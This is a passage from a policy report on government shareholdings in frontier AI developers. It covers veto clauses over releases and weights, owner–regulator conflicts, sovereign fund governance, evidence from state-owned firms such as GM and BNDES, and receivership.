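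**Model weights.** The draft includes derived models because a company could keep the original weights at home and use the model's answers to train a smaller one abroad. But nearly every new model learns something from an older one, so the schedule should define how much makes a model derived. If a domestic site fails, the company may need to move its service to a foreign site within minutes, and the list of approved data centers lets it do so without waiting 45 working days. An official could misuse the clause by removing an ally's data centers from the list during a trade dispute, so any removal should require the company's agreement, except after a security breach.

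The **dangerous release** clause is the most valuable and the hardest to write. The word "dangerous" alone would give the agency the kind of open discretion that the European court rejected in the French case. The schedule might instead set the threshold at breaking into a specified, defended test network without human help in more than one of ten attempts. For biology, it might compare how many novices complete a specified laboratory task with the model and with only an internet search. Somebody also has to decide when to change these tests. If the agency could lower the threshold alone, it could veto any release, so it should be able to lower it only through a published rule that applies to all developers.

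A refusal would block the release. An approval at the end of the normal period would not delay the release if the company had sent its results 30 days ahead, because 20 working days normally fit within that time. An extension would add about two weeks, so a company that released four covered models a year could lose eight weeks to extensions while its competitors lost none. A delay or refusal would be hard to justify if a competitor had already released a model with the same score, because it would protect almost nobody. The draft could allow the release automatically in that case, but the company would then benefit whenever a rival was careless.

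The clause also leaves a large gap because it covers only access by outsiders. A company can do harm with a model that only its own staff use, for example by giving it control of software agents connected to the internet. Extending the veto to internal use would let the agency stop the company's research at any time. It would be safer to require notice of internal use above the threshold, and leave the power to stop it to a general law.

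The opportunity for political misuse is greatest here, because a delayed release can cost a company a lot of money. An administration might hint that approval would come sooner if the model were kinder to the President. The ban on conditions makes this a breach of contract, but the company would have to prove it happened, and it would hesitate to sue an agency whose approval it needs again in three months. A public log of all contacts between officials and the company during a review would help. Courts might also be stricter than they would be with a steelmaker. *Tools of Statecraft* found no constitutional right that the U.S. Steel share appeared to infringe, but an AI company could argue that a veto over releasing a model restricts speech.

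**Deadlines.** Automatic consent, which approves a request if the agency misses its deadline, protects the company from an agency that never answers, but it can also approve requests nobody has read. The federal government shut down for 43 days in late 2025. With a deadline shorter than that, a request that arrived on the first day would have been approved before anyone returned to read it. The agency should therefore have staff who can keep working through a shutdown, paid for by fees if necessary.

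A court can reverse a sale of the company by declaring it void, but it cannot retrieve every copy of the weights once someone has copied them. The draft therefore adds a payment, though a company close to bankruptcy might not be able to pay it. For the weights, the government would do better to insist on technical controls that require two people, one from outside the company, to approve any export.

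## Holding the shares: separating the owner from the regulator

The draft term sheet gives the dividend-paying shares to a public fund and the vetoes to a testing agency to avoid a conflict of interest. If the same officials held the shares and decided on releases, every release they blocked would lower the value of their holding. A separate fund removes that problem only if the people who run it, and the people who can dismiss them, have no say over regulation.

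### How ownership could soften regulation

Regulation often makes a company less valuable, because fines, recalls and delayed releases cost money. A government that owns shares in the company bears part of that loss, so it may enforce its own rules less. Latitude Media reports that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge gave this warning about AI companies. Axios noted that a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models.

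Huddleston and DeHaven describe two more ways the conflict could spread. A procurement office might favour a company that the government partly owns over a better supplier. A president might also press the company to serve political goals and justify this as protecting the public's investment. The concern extends beyond free-market critics. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* does not reject a wealth fund outright, but argues that ownership would give the government an incentive to remove regulations that hinder the companies.

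The conflict could also affect officials who do not test models. AI companies need a lot of electricity, and federal regulators have been working on rules for how fast data centers can connect to the grid and what share of upgrade costs they must pay. Latitude Media points out that a government with shares in AI developers would gain from fast connections and low charges, even if households then paid more for power.

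Michael Bloomberg (2026), the media owner and former mayor of New York, makes a broader argument about corruption in *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*. He expects that under government ownership, companies would succeed through political connections rather than better products, and would choose politically safe projects over risky ones. Large companies already have the lobbyists to shape rules in their favour, and he thinks a government that owned part of them would help them keep out startups. His example of government and industry growing too close is the defence industry, but it fits his argument poorly because the main American defence companies are privately owned, and the government's power over them comes mostly from being their customer.

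David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned in June that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he believes has already begun, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He fears abuses worse than favouritism, such as a government using AI to rewrite history, spy on Americans and withhold benefits from people who disobey. Sacks was responding to Sanders's plan for half-ownership, and his argument is against state control of the models. A silent 5% stake gives nobody the power to change a model's answers, but it could give officials an excuse to ask for changes, and a company that wants government contracts might agree.

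### Evidence from industries that states both owned and regulated

The best evidence for the objection comes from Australian electricity. After reforms in the 1990s, some states sold the companies that distribute power to homes and others kept them. *Ownership, regulation, and financial disparity* (Mountain, 2019) compared 225 distributors in five countries between 2002 and 2013. It found that Australian regulators allowed government-owned distributors much higher revenues and asset values than private ones, even after adjusting for differences such as size. It found no such gap in the other countries.

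Mountain's explanation is that the regulators let every company charge customers as if it borrowed at private rates, while the state governments could borrow more cheaply. If a company may earn 7% on its network and its government owner borrows at 4%, every extra billion dollars invested in the network brings the government $30 million a year, paid by customers. In 2011 large energy users asked for rules that reflected what governments paid to borrow. The rule-making commission refused, with the support of the states that owned distributors.

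Similar favouritism appeared in European telecommunications. Where governments held large stakes in the former telephone monopolies, regulators tended to let those companies charge new competitors more to connect to their networks. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

Private ownership doesn't keep politics out either. From 1964 to 2014, electricity rates were more likely to show signs of manipulation before elections at American for-profit utilities than at government-owned ones.

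The Australian states owned whole monopolies, whose customers had no other supplier. A government with a 5% stake in an AI developer would gain far less from favouring it, and the developer's rivals would complain loudly. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* cites OECD findings of politically motivated interference, but these also concern state-owned enterprises, so the same caution applies. The European result suggests that independent regulators help, but not that they remove the problem.

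### Whether $8.5 billion would change a decision

Suppose the government holds 5% of OpenAI, a stake worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If the government then orders OpenAI to hold back a model and the company's value falls by 20%, the government's stake loses about $8.5 billion.

The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so $8.5 billion is about eleven hours of spending. As Avi-Yonah points out, the government also loses no cash unless it sells its shares at the lower price. Nobody looking at the whole budget would allow a dangerous release to save that much.

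Defenders of public stakes can also reply that the government already gains when companies do well, because it taxes their profits. People rarely argue that the corporate tax makes the government unfit to regulate companies, yet the tax interest is much larger than a 5% stake. If investors value OpenAI by the profits they expect after a 21% tax, a $170.4 billion fall in value means about $215.7 billion less profit before tax. The Treasury's share of that is $45.3 billion, more than five times its loss on the shares. The true figure is lower, since OpenAI can deduct past losses and will earn some of its profits abroad.

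Unlike a general tax, a stake in a single company gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals, which supports the critics' case. If the order sends OpenAI's customers to Anthropic, the Treasury can tax Anthropic's extra profits, but its OpenAI shares are still worth less. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would weaken this motive, though the government would still have reason to protect them from newcomers, and joint ownership could also affect how hard they compete.

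The loss matters much more to some officials than to others. A scientist who tests models for pathogen risks has no reason to care about an $8.5 billion loss on someone else's accounts unless her boss cares about it, but a fund manager would care a great deal. In *The Shareholder's Brake*, the newsletter scenarica imagines a fund manager who attends a meeting about a six-month delay and, as duty requires, honestly points out what the delay will cost. The newsletter estimates that the public would lose more than $2 billion if the delay cut the company's value by 10%, but the correct figure is nearly $4.3 billion. The simplest remedy is to keep the fund manager out of meetings where officials discuss delays.

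A cabinet secretary who does several jobs is harder to exclude from decisions where those jobs conflict. Avi-Yonah recounts that Schmidt and Fisher, the former heads of the CHIPS programme, responded to the Intel deal by asking whether policymakers would set chip strategy "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders". The Commerce Secretary has to act as both, because the Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, administers export controls on chips, and since 2023 has housed the government's main centre for testing AI models.

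A president may care less about the money than about how a gain or loss looks to voters. Trump regularly boasts about the government's gain on Intel. If he had promised voters a share of the AI boom, it would be embarrassing to explain why his own government's order had cut the value of that share by a fifth.

A 5% stake is therefore unlikely to corrupt a regulator through its effect on the budget. The danger comes from people whose careers or reputations depend on the share price, so the holding arrangements should keep them away from regulatory decisions. At 50% the budget would begin to matter too, because the same order would cost the government $85 billion.

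### Who holds public shares, and who can direct them

By October 2026, the Trump administration had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the newspaper that the portfolio had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Other governments have set up bodies to hold their shares, as the United States did when it rescued AIG.

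| Holder | Who appoints its leaders | Who votes the shares | What it publishes | What politicians can direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | The government appoints the central bank's board, which appoints the fund's chief executive | The fund's managers at the central bank | All its holdings, and its votes five days before each meeting | The general mandate, but not single investments or votes |
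| Alaska Permanent Fund | The governor appoints all six trustees, two of them from the cabinet | The fund's staff and outside managers, under the trustees' policy | Its holdings and returns; the trustees meet in public | How much of the earnings to spend; the trustees choose the investments |
| UK Financial Investments, 2008–2018 | The Treasury appointed its chair | Its own staff | Its mandate and annual reports | The mandate and the approval of sales, but formally not the banks' daily business |
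| UK Government Investments, since 2016 | The Treasury appoints its chair | Its staff or the responsible ministry, depending on the company | Annual reports | Almost anything, because ministers remain the shareholders |
| AIG trust, 2009–2011 | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York chose three trustees after consulting the Treasury | The trustees | The trust agreement | No votes; sales needed the New York Fed's approval |

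Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It avoids most conflicts with Norwegian regulators by investing only abroad, and it may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. An American fund that held shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would own companies that its own government regulates, so copying Norway's rules would not give it the same protection. A closer parallel is the oil company Equinor, because the Norwegian state owns two-thirds of it. In 2022 the government moved responsibility for those shares from the petroleum ministry, which regulated the industry, to the trade ministry.

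Even the Norwegian fund has shown how a large holding can affect policy. In November 2025, parliament suspended the system under which the fund excludes companies on ethical grounds. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell some of its biggest technology holdings, such as Microsoft and Amazon. A public owner thus relaxed a standard because applying it might have been expensive, although parliament acted openly and the rules concerned what the fund could own rather than how Norway regulated the companies.

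OpenAI's Altman modeled his proposed fund on Alaska's. Alaska invested its oil money around the world, so strict regulation of Alaskan drilling barely changes what its fund is worth. Altman's fund, however, would hold shares in the AI developers themselves. To get the same protection, it would have to sell most of those shares and invest the money elsewhere.

Alaska has been less successful at protecting the people who run the fund. In December 2021 the trustees dismissed its chief executive, Angela Rodell, after a year of record returns. She called it political retribution for opposing larger withdrawals that the governor wanted. The legislature's investigators did not find that he had ordered the dismissal, but suspicion was hard to avoid because two of the six trustees sat in his cabinet.

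Britain created UK Financial Investments to hold its shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds at arm's length after the financial crisis. Ministers still wanted RBS to lend more and pay its bankers less. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that they were interfering in the bank and that the holding company had become a fig leaf for government control. UK Government Investments, which later absorbed it, has only an advisory role for many other companies, so the same minister may own, fund and regulate a company.

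At AIG, the New York Fed put the government's shares in a trust to keep voting power in the company separate from its own duties as a supervisor and central bank. Three private citizens controlled nearly 80% of the votes on the Treasury's behalf. The trust kept officials from controlling those votes, but they could still influence AIG without going through the trustees because the company depended on government loans. When AIG's plan to pay large bonuses became a scandal in March 2009, the Treasury Secretary called the company's chief executive directly.

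Malaysia's 1MDB shows how badly a holding body can fail without any independence. The fund's articles required the prime minister's written approval for investments and board appointments. American prosecutors estimate that officials and their associates stole $4.5 billion from the fund.

The US administration has not chosen a holder for any AI shares. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, Treasury Secretary Bessent favoured putting them in Trump accounts, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Individual accounts would have no public fund manager to argue against a delay, but millions of parents would see the share price. An $8.5 billion loss would be roughly $120 for each American child, and some voters would blame the regulator.

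Anthropic has proposed a version in which the state holds no shares, so government officials would have none to protect. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that in October Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares, if stockholders approved, to a Public Benefit Fund within the company. The public would have no control over the money, and Anthropic has yet to explain how it will govern the fund or choose who benefits.

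### Independence costs influence

Kalash accepts small public stakes but wants them to be "structurally passive". A separate fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended. The fund could not influence models' outputs or protect a company from competitors, and ownership would bring no immunity from antitrust or liability law. These limits would prevent much of what Bloomberg and Sacks fear.

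A fund that never votes would also disappoint people who want public ownership to give the public a voice. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the real question is whether the public will have any meaningful say as a few companies remake work and public debate. They criticize the administration for taking the Intel shares with almost no public discussion. They point out that many European governments own parts of large companies and see this as a way to keep jobs from moving abroad. A non-voting fund could not use its shares to protect jobs in this way.

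No single shareholder can satisfy both sides. Under the term sheet, the fund is a silent shareholder and the testing agency has a few vetoes, so the public has a say over dangerous releases but not over layoffs or wages. A government that wants influence over those too could give the fund votes and publish the goals the fund must pursue, as the Sanders commission would. It would then need stronger barriers between the fund and the regulators, because the fund would have both political aims and money at stake.

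Legislation makes it easier to build barriers between the government's roles as owner and regulator. Avi-Yonah thinks the conflict is somewhat smaller if Congress has to pass a law, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that their proposed tax would come with conflict-of-interest rules that negotiated deals lack. But a law that creates a fund without those rules would make the conflict permanent.

### A checklist for judging a holding body

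The Intel stake is a useful test case because its main terms are public.

| Question | A good answer | The Intel stake |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can remove the people in charge? | Several people choose them for staggered fixed terms; nobody can dismiss them over a vote or a price fall | The President can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time |
| How does the holder vote? | Under a published policy, with every vote published | With Intel's board, apart from exceptions that include serious damage to its relationship with the government |
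| Can it see regulators' files? | No, and regulators cannot see its plans to buy or sell | The same department holds the shares and administers chip export controls |
| Do regulators treat companies equally? | The law forbids them to consider public ownership, and an outside auditor compares their decisions | No such rule in the published terms |
| Can the public see who talks to whom? | The government publishes all contacts with the company within weeks | Many details came out only through a shareholder's lawsuit |
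| When does it sell? | On a schedule or at a trigger fixed in advance | It has been free to sell since August 2026 but never has to |

The removal rule may be the hardest to secure in the United States. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a fixed term might not stop a President from firing them. Private trustees, like those at AIG, might be safer, though a court could treat the trustees of a large permanent fund as government officials. If the President can dismiss both the head of the fund and the head of the testing agency, keeping the two bodies separate achieves little.

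The fund and the regulator should not have access to each other's files. If the fund saw unpublished test results, it could not lawfully trade on them, so keeping them from the fund leaves it free to sell its shares. If the regulator knew that the fund planned to sell next month, it might feel pressure to delay announcing bad news. The bar should also cover the ministers who oversee the two bodies, or a single person could still receive both sets of papers.

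Equal enforcement is difficult to check. An auditor could compare how long the agency takes to review models with similar test scores from companies with and without state shareholdings, but with only a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen major releases a year, the averages would prove little. The auditor would learn more by reading the written reasons for each decision and asking whether they would have justified treating a competitor the same way. Procurement would be easier to examine under Kalash's proposal for open tenders and audit trails, which would leave a record of the losing bids.

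Rules that require the government to publish its contacts with a company must cover telephone calls and apply to the White House. At U.S. Steel, a call from the Commerce Secretary was apparently enough to change a decision about a plant, and a record of votes would not have revealed that call.

A rule requiring the fund to sell its shares gradually would reduce the conflict between owning and regulating the company, as well as help control it. If a fund received $42.6 billion of OpenAI shares and sold a fifth of the original holding each year, it would have $17 billion left after three years at an unchanged price. A 20% fall would then cost it $3.4 billion instead of $8.5 billion. The public would give up some of the gain if OpenAI kept growing, but it would keep the money from the sales whatever happened to the company. Ministers should not choose when the fund sells, because they could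 time sales around an election or a regulatory announcement. Britain dealt with this problem when it sold its remaining shares in NatWest, formerly RBS. From August 2021, the government let the investment bank Morgan Stanley decide when to sell them on the stock market, within preset limits on price and volume.

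## What government shareholders have done to companies and their investment

In 2009 the US government became the majority owner of General Motors, which it had promised not to run. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June, and when it emerged about six weeks later, the Treasury held 61% of the shares. The rest belonged to a health-care trust for retired workers, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old company's creditors.

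### General Motors, 2009 to 2013

The Obama administration published rules for its conduct as a shareholder. It would set any conditions before investing, leave daily decisions to managers, put no government employees on the board, and sell its shares as soon as practical. It would vote only on electing directors and on major events such as mergers.

The Treasury held 61% of the votes in GM after its bankruptcy, which gave it a lot of power, and it chose most of the company's first board. But the government gave its clearest order before it owned any shares. In March 2009, when the company needed loans to survive, the administration asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and he did.

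The rules did not bind Congress. GM was cutting its dealer network to save money, and the Treasury had pushed it to go faster. In December 2009 Congress gave the rejected dealers a right to arbitration. About 1,100 of them used it, and GM offered to take back 661. GM also dropped a plan to import small cars from China after the union and members of Congress objected, and built small cars in Michigan instead. Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the bailout, persuaded GM's chief executive to delay closing a parts warehouse in Massachusetts.

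As a condition of the bailout, a Treasury official had to approve the pay of GM's top executives. He generally limited their cash salaries to $500,000 and required them to take much of the rest in stock that they could not sell right away. GM's managers complained that this made it harder to recruit.

The Treasury sold nearly half of its shares when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010, and the last of them in December 2013. It had put in $49.5 billion and recovered about $39 billion, a loss of roughly 21%. The loss doesn't show that the government ran GM badly, because it had rescued a company that private lenders would not finance. In 2011 GM earned a record $7.6 billion, helped by a bankruptcy that had wiped out much of its debt. The treatment of GM's dealers is better evidence of harm from political interference, but Congress interfered there by passing a law, which it could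 have done even if the government had owned no shares.

### Share prices after a sovereign wealth fund buys

Rescues are weak evidence of what happens when a state buys into a healthy company. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign wealth funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. After accounting for general market movements, share prices rose around the announcement by an average of 0.84% when a sovereign fund bought and 4.82% when a private investor did.

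Most of that gap arose because the funds picked larger and more profitable companies than private buyers did. Investors responded positively to the funds' purchases, but after adjusting for these differences and for the terms of the deals, Bortolotti and colleagues still found a discount of 1.31 percentage points relative to private purchases.

The market's reaction depended partly on the rights a fund took. When the fund appointed a director, each extra percentage point of the company it bought lowered the reaction by about 0.1 points. When a politically directed fund took majority control, the estimated reaction was 27.5 points worse, but that figure probably rests on few deals because funds seldom bought control.

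Norway's fund was an exception. The market reacted better when the fund bought larger stakes, and Fotak told the University at Buffalo (2015) that regulators should therefore judge sovereign funds individually. The Norwegian fund never took control or a board seat in the sample, so its record supports passive holdings by an independent fund but is not evidence about an independent fund that appoints directors.

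It also buys only foreign shares. Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, in *Taming Leviathan*, found that the discount was larger when funds invested in their own country and when the funds came from non-democratic states. An American fund that held shares in American AI developers would have only the first disadvantage.

The longer-term results are weaker than they look. Bortolotti and colleagues found that three years after a sovereign fund invested, return on assets (a company's profit as a percentage of its total assets) had fallen by 1.8 percentage points, a change 2.6 points worse than at similar companies with a new private investor. Chance could produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten. The gap after two years was 7 points, but most of it came from a jump at the comparison companies that had almost disappeared a year later. Sales growth gives critics stronger support, since its change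 over three years was 12.3 points worse at companies with a sovereign fund than at the comparison companies.

### What lenders charge

A government shareholder can make lending to a company safer, because it may pay the company's debts to avoid the embarrassment of a default. But managers who expect a rescue may take more risks. Borisova, Fotak and colleagues (2015), in *Government ownership and the cost of debt*, used bonds from 43 countries to test which effect was stronger. Companies with a government shareholder generally paid more to borrow than companies without one. They paid less during financial crises, or if they were likely to get into financial trouble, when a possible rescue matters most to lenders.

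In a 2012 draft of *Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt*, whose figures may differ from the final ones, Borisova, Fotak and colleagues estimate that companies with government shareholders paid 52 basis points more on their debt in normal years and 24 less during the crisis of 2008 to 2010. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 52 basis points on $10 billion of debt is $52 million a year. Among companies with risky, low-rated bonds, those with a domestic government shareholder paid 72 basis points less over the whole period.

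A company's borrowing cost depends on the size of the government's stake, but the relationship is not linear. Borisova and Megginson (2011), in *Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?*, studied companies that governments were selling. For each percentage point a government sold, the company's borrowing cost rose by three quarters of a basis point, or 30 basis points for a sale of 40%. Yet fully privatized companies paid less to borrow than partly privatized ones. In China, Shailer and Wang, in *Government ownership and the cost of debt for Chinese listed corporations*, found that state-controlled companies borrowed more cheaply than private ones, especially when they were in distress. Lenders may dislike partial state ownership most because they cannot tell whether the state would support the company.

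### Brazil's development bank as a minority shareholder

The most favourable evidence comes from Brazil, where the national development bank, BNDES, holds minority stakes in many listed companies. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio found that these stakes raised companies' return on assets, and also raised investment at companies that had good projects but little access to finance.

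In *Capitalismo de Estado no Brasil*, the thesis that preceded the article, Inoue (2011) followed 293 companies as their ownership changed, so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the results. From 1995 to 2002, return on assets was about 5.2 percentage points higher when BNDES was a direct or indirect shareholder. From 2003 to 2009, he found no significant effect. He suggests that companies no longer needed BNDES because they could raise money elsewhere, as Brazil's stock market had grown from 19% of national income in 1995 to 73% in 2009. The stakes made no measurable difference to companies' market value in either period.

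A follow-up paper, *What Do State-Owned Development Banks Do?* (Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues, 2015), supports that explanation. It studied 286 listed companies between 2002 and 2009 and found that neither the bank's loans nor its shareholdings consistently changed profits or investment. The subsidized loans did lower companies' interest bills, so public money ended up with their shareholders. The bank was not bailing out weak companies, so bailouts cannot explain the result. Companies that had donated to candidates who won elections were more likely to get loans.

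Lazzarini and colleagues could not see benefits that spread to other companies, such as a supplier learning a new technique. They also studied only listed companies, which tend to be larger and better funded than the bank's other clients.

### The American stakes of 2025 and 2026

The US government's recent stakes in companies have produced striking share prices. Rami and Griffin (2026), in *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*, write that the government's involvement has undoubtedly lifted many of the companies' shares. But the government usually provided more than a shareholder, so these gains are little evidence of what government ownership does by itself.

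| Company | What came with the stake | Share price by mid to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MP Materials | $400 million and a ten-year purchase contract that guarantees minimum earnings | Up more than 150% within five weeks, then down 27% over the next year |
| Trilogy Metals | Approval of a road to its mining claims in Alaska | From $2.09 to $10.60 within days, then back to $3.62 |
| Lithium Americas | New terms on an existing federal loan | Down by about half |

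The figures for Lithium Americas come from *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a commentary by the investment bank Jefferies, which says that investors saw the deal mainly as dilution. A guaranteed minimum income or a road would raise a mine's value whoever owned the shares, so a gain in value can't be credited to government ownership alone. The same is true of Intel's rise, since demand for its chips was growing anyway.

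The share prices of MP and Trilogy also jumped early and then partly fell back, as we would expect if traders were betting on attention from the White House. Even a lasting rise would not prove that a company was investing more, though it would let the company raise money more cheaply by issuing new shares.

### Whether state ownership brings stagnation

R Street claims that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". Its three main cases are Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and Renault. None of them involved a state buying a small stake in a thriving technology company.

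R Street blames the German state's stake in Deutsche Telekom for slow broadband, arguing that political protection gave the company little reason to replace its copper lines. The state still owned about three quarters of the company after its 1996 listing, and its stake did not fall below half until around 2001, so part of this evidence concerns majority ownership. The company had also inherited a national monopoly, and a private monopolist would have the same reason to protect old lines. R Street compares Germany with Scandinavia, which moved faster, but the Swedish and Norwegian states owned large parts of their own former monopolies, Telia and Telenor, throughout those years. Competition and regulation probably explain more of the difference than ownership does.

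R Street concedes that Airbus is a mixed case. European governments created it, and it has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019. The A380, its largest aircraft, ran more than two years late, at an initial cost of $7 billion according to R Street, and the leaders of France and Germany then interfered by bargaining over which country would lose jobs. But the German government owned no shares in Airbus's parent company at the time. The carmaker DaimlerChrysler held the German stake, and the chancellor intervened because the factories were in Germany. In 2013 the company's owners agreed to end most of the governments' special rights over it while letting them keep shares, which suggests that the rights had done more harm than the shares.

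The French state defeated Renault's board over voting rules, which is good evidence that a minority shareholder can get its way. But R Street gives no evidence that Renault's cars or investment suffered, and the company reported record operating profits in 2016.

Selection bias is a problem for any list like this. States often buy companies that are already failing, as with GM, so a simple comparison of state-owned and private companies makes state ownership look responsible for problems that existed before the purchase. Sovereign funds, by contrast, chose unusually profitable companies, and high profits tend to fall back towards the average whoever invests. Bortolotti and colleagues tried to correct for selection by matching each purchase to a similar private one, but R Street doesn't attempt anything comparable.

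R Street leaves out successes such as TSMC. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of the company's capital in 1987 and still owns about 6% of it, and TSMC is now the world's largest contract chipmaker. One success and three failures are too few to prove a general rule, but TSMC is enough to show that "reliably" is too strong.

Majority control by politically directed owners seems to hurt companies, while small passive stakes do little measurable harm. The effect of minority holders who appoint directors is less clear. R Street Institute argues that officials who co-own AI systems would end up deciding which technical approaches get developed. That fear is reasonable if the state owns half of the industry and votes its shares, but it has little relevance to a 5% non-voting stake.

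### Raising tens of billions of dollars a year

Brazil's experience suggests that public money changes investment mainly where private money is scarce. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, so it is not short of private money as Brazilian manufacturers were in the 1990s. Public money is more likely to change investment at a smaller developer such as Cohere. But even a leading developer could quickly run short of money if investors lost confidence, because a company that spends $40 billion a year more than it earns needs their support every few months.

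Applying the 1.31% discount to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which gives about $11 billion, stretches the study much too far. Bortolotti and colleagues estimate an average discount of just over $60 million per purchase, which implies companies worth around $4.6 billion, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's size. They also compared state buyers with private buyers, whereas a donated stake has no buyer and doesn't take the place of a private investment.

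The borrowing studies imply smaller sums. On $50 billion of debt, an extra 52 basis points would cost $260 million a year, while the 72-point reduction for risky borrowers would save $360 million a year. A loss-making AI developer looks more like the risky borrowers, so a public stake might well make its debt cheaper. Taxpayers would provide that discount by taking on a risk that does not appear in any budget.

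Such a guarantee could matter far more for whether investors supply money than for the return they demand. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that OpenAI is in financial difficulty and offered the government a 5% stake as a signal to the market. Investors could expect contracts to follow if the government became the company's "chief salesperson". His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital. If Mallaby is right, giving away 5% could bring in more private money than the shares are worth, but only until investors discovered that the government had promised nothing.

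A stake can also deter investors. Rami and Griffin report that Siebert Financial, which owns Intel shares, has not bought more because a court might cancel the government's holding. An AI developer that had to raise money from investors every year would be more exposed to such doubt, so it would have a strong interest in the stake being clearly authorized by statute.

### Paying and keeping researchers

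The academic studies above measure share prices, profits, investment and debt, but not resignations. GM's pay limits are the nearest precedent, and they would be ruinous at a frontier developer. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is 200 times the cash salary that most of GM's top executives could earn under the limits. But GM's limits came from the bailout law, and a government that accepts donated shares need not impose them.

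Dilution would affect researchers more directly, because much of their wealth is in the company's stock. If a company gave the state 5% in new shares, an employee with $10 million of stock would lose about $500,000, which is irritating but bearable. Under Sanders's plan for the state to own half the company, the same employee would lose $5 million.

His bill would also distort how companies pay people afterwards. A $1 million cash bonus would cost the private owners $500,000 before tax, because the public fund would bear the other half. A $1 million stock grant would cost them the full amount, because the company would owe the fund matching shares. Companies would therefore prefer to pay in cash, which loss-making developers are short of, while their competitors abroad could keep paying in stock.

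Some researchers might leave on principle if the government became a shareholder. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. They were objecting to the work, since the government owned no part of Google. A passive government stake would give such employees less to object to than a government-appointed director who could steer the company towards military customers.

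### Selling abroad and attracting foreign investors

In 2010, when the US government was its largest shareholder, GM sold more vehicles in China than in the United States for the first time. The government's stake evidently didn't deter Chinese buyers. A foreign ministry that uses an American AI model in its daily work has more at stake than a car buyer, because it has to worry about who can see its data and who can switch the service off.

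Customers' concerns about a government stake depend more on government control than on share ownership. The United States and several of its allies excluded the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks even though Huawei says its employees own it. American law already lets the authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. A 5% stake without votes would add nothing to those powers, although foreign competitors would mention it when selling to customers. A golden share over releases or exports would give customers a better reason for concern, because Washington could use it to stop a company from serving them.

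When Intel announced its deal in 2025, it warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales the year before, and could bring it under foreign subsidy laws. The European Union has had such a law since 2023. Companies must report money from non-European governments when they bid for very large public contracts or buy large European businesses, and the European Commission can forbid the deal. Cash that a government pays for new shares can count as money that must be reported, so Canada's investment in Cohere could cause more difficulty under this law than Altman's donated shares.

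Foreign investors already own stakes in AI companies alongside governments. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic, which has not visibly discouraged other investors. Foreign investors might be warier of a company's home government, which can change the law as well as vote its shares. In 2019 Fiat Chrysler withdrew its offer to merge with Renault after the French state, which owned 15% of Renault, asked for more time. Fiat Chrysler blamed political conditions in France. It then merged with Peugeot's parent company, in which a French state bank held about 12%, so it was evidently willing to accept a state shareholder that did not delay the deal.

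## Placing an AI company in receivership: trigger, powers and exit

A government that owns shares in a company still has to work through the company's managers, whereas a receiver replaces them. Lawmakers have mostly reserved this power for industries such as banking and water supply, where a sudden stop would hurt people who had no part in the company's mistakes. Nobody has yet placed a frontier AI company in receivership, so the evidence comes from those industries.

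### How receivership works in other industries

An American court can appoint a receiver while it hears a lawsuit. The court's order lists what the receiver may do, and the receiver needs the judge's approval for large steps such as selling the business. The company doesn't have to be insolvent. In 2015 a Delaware court appointed a custodian, a similar official, at TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two main owners could not agree on how to run it. The court eventually approved a sale to one of them. Many states also let health officials ask a court to appoint a receiver for a nursing home whose residents are in danger, even if the home can pay its bills.

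*Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes a faster procedure for banks. Before 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years and returned only part of depositors' money, so depositors rushed to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Congress then created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees deposits up to a limit, now $250,000. When a bank fails, its regulator closes it, usually on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC tries to sell the deposits and loans to another bank over the weekend so that the branches can open on Monday. If a sale will take longer, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that keeps the failed bank's contracts going.

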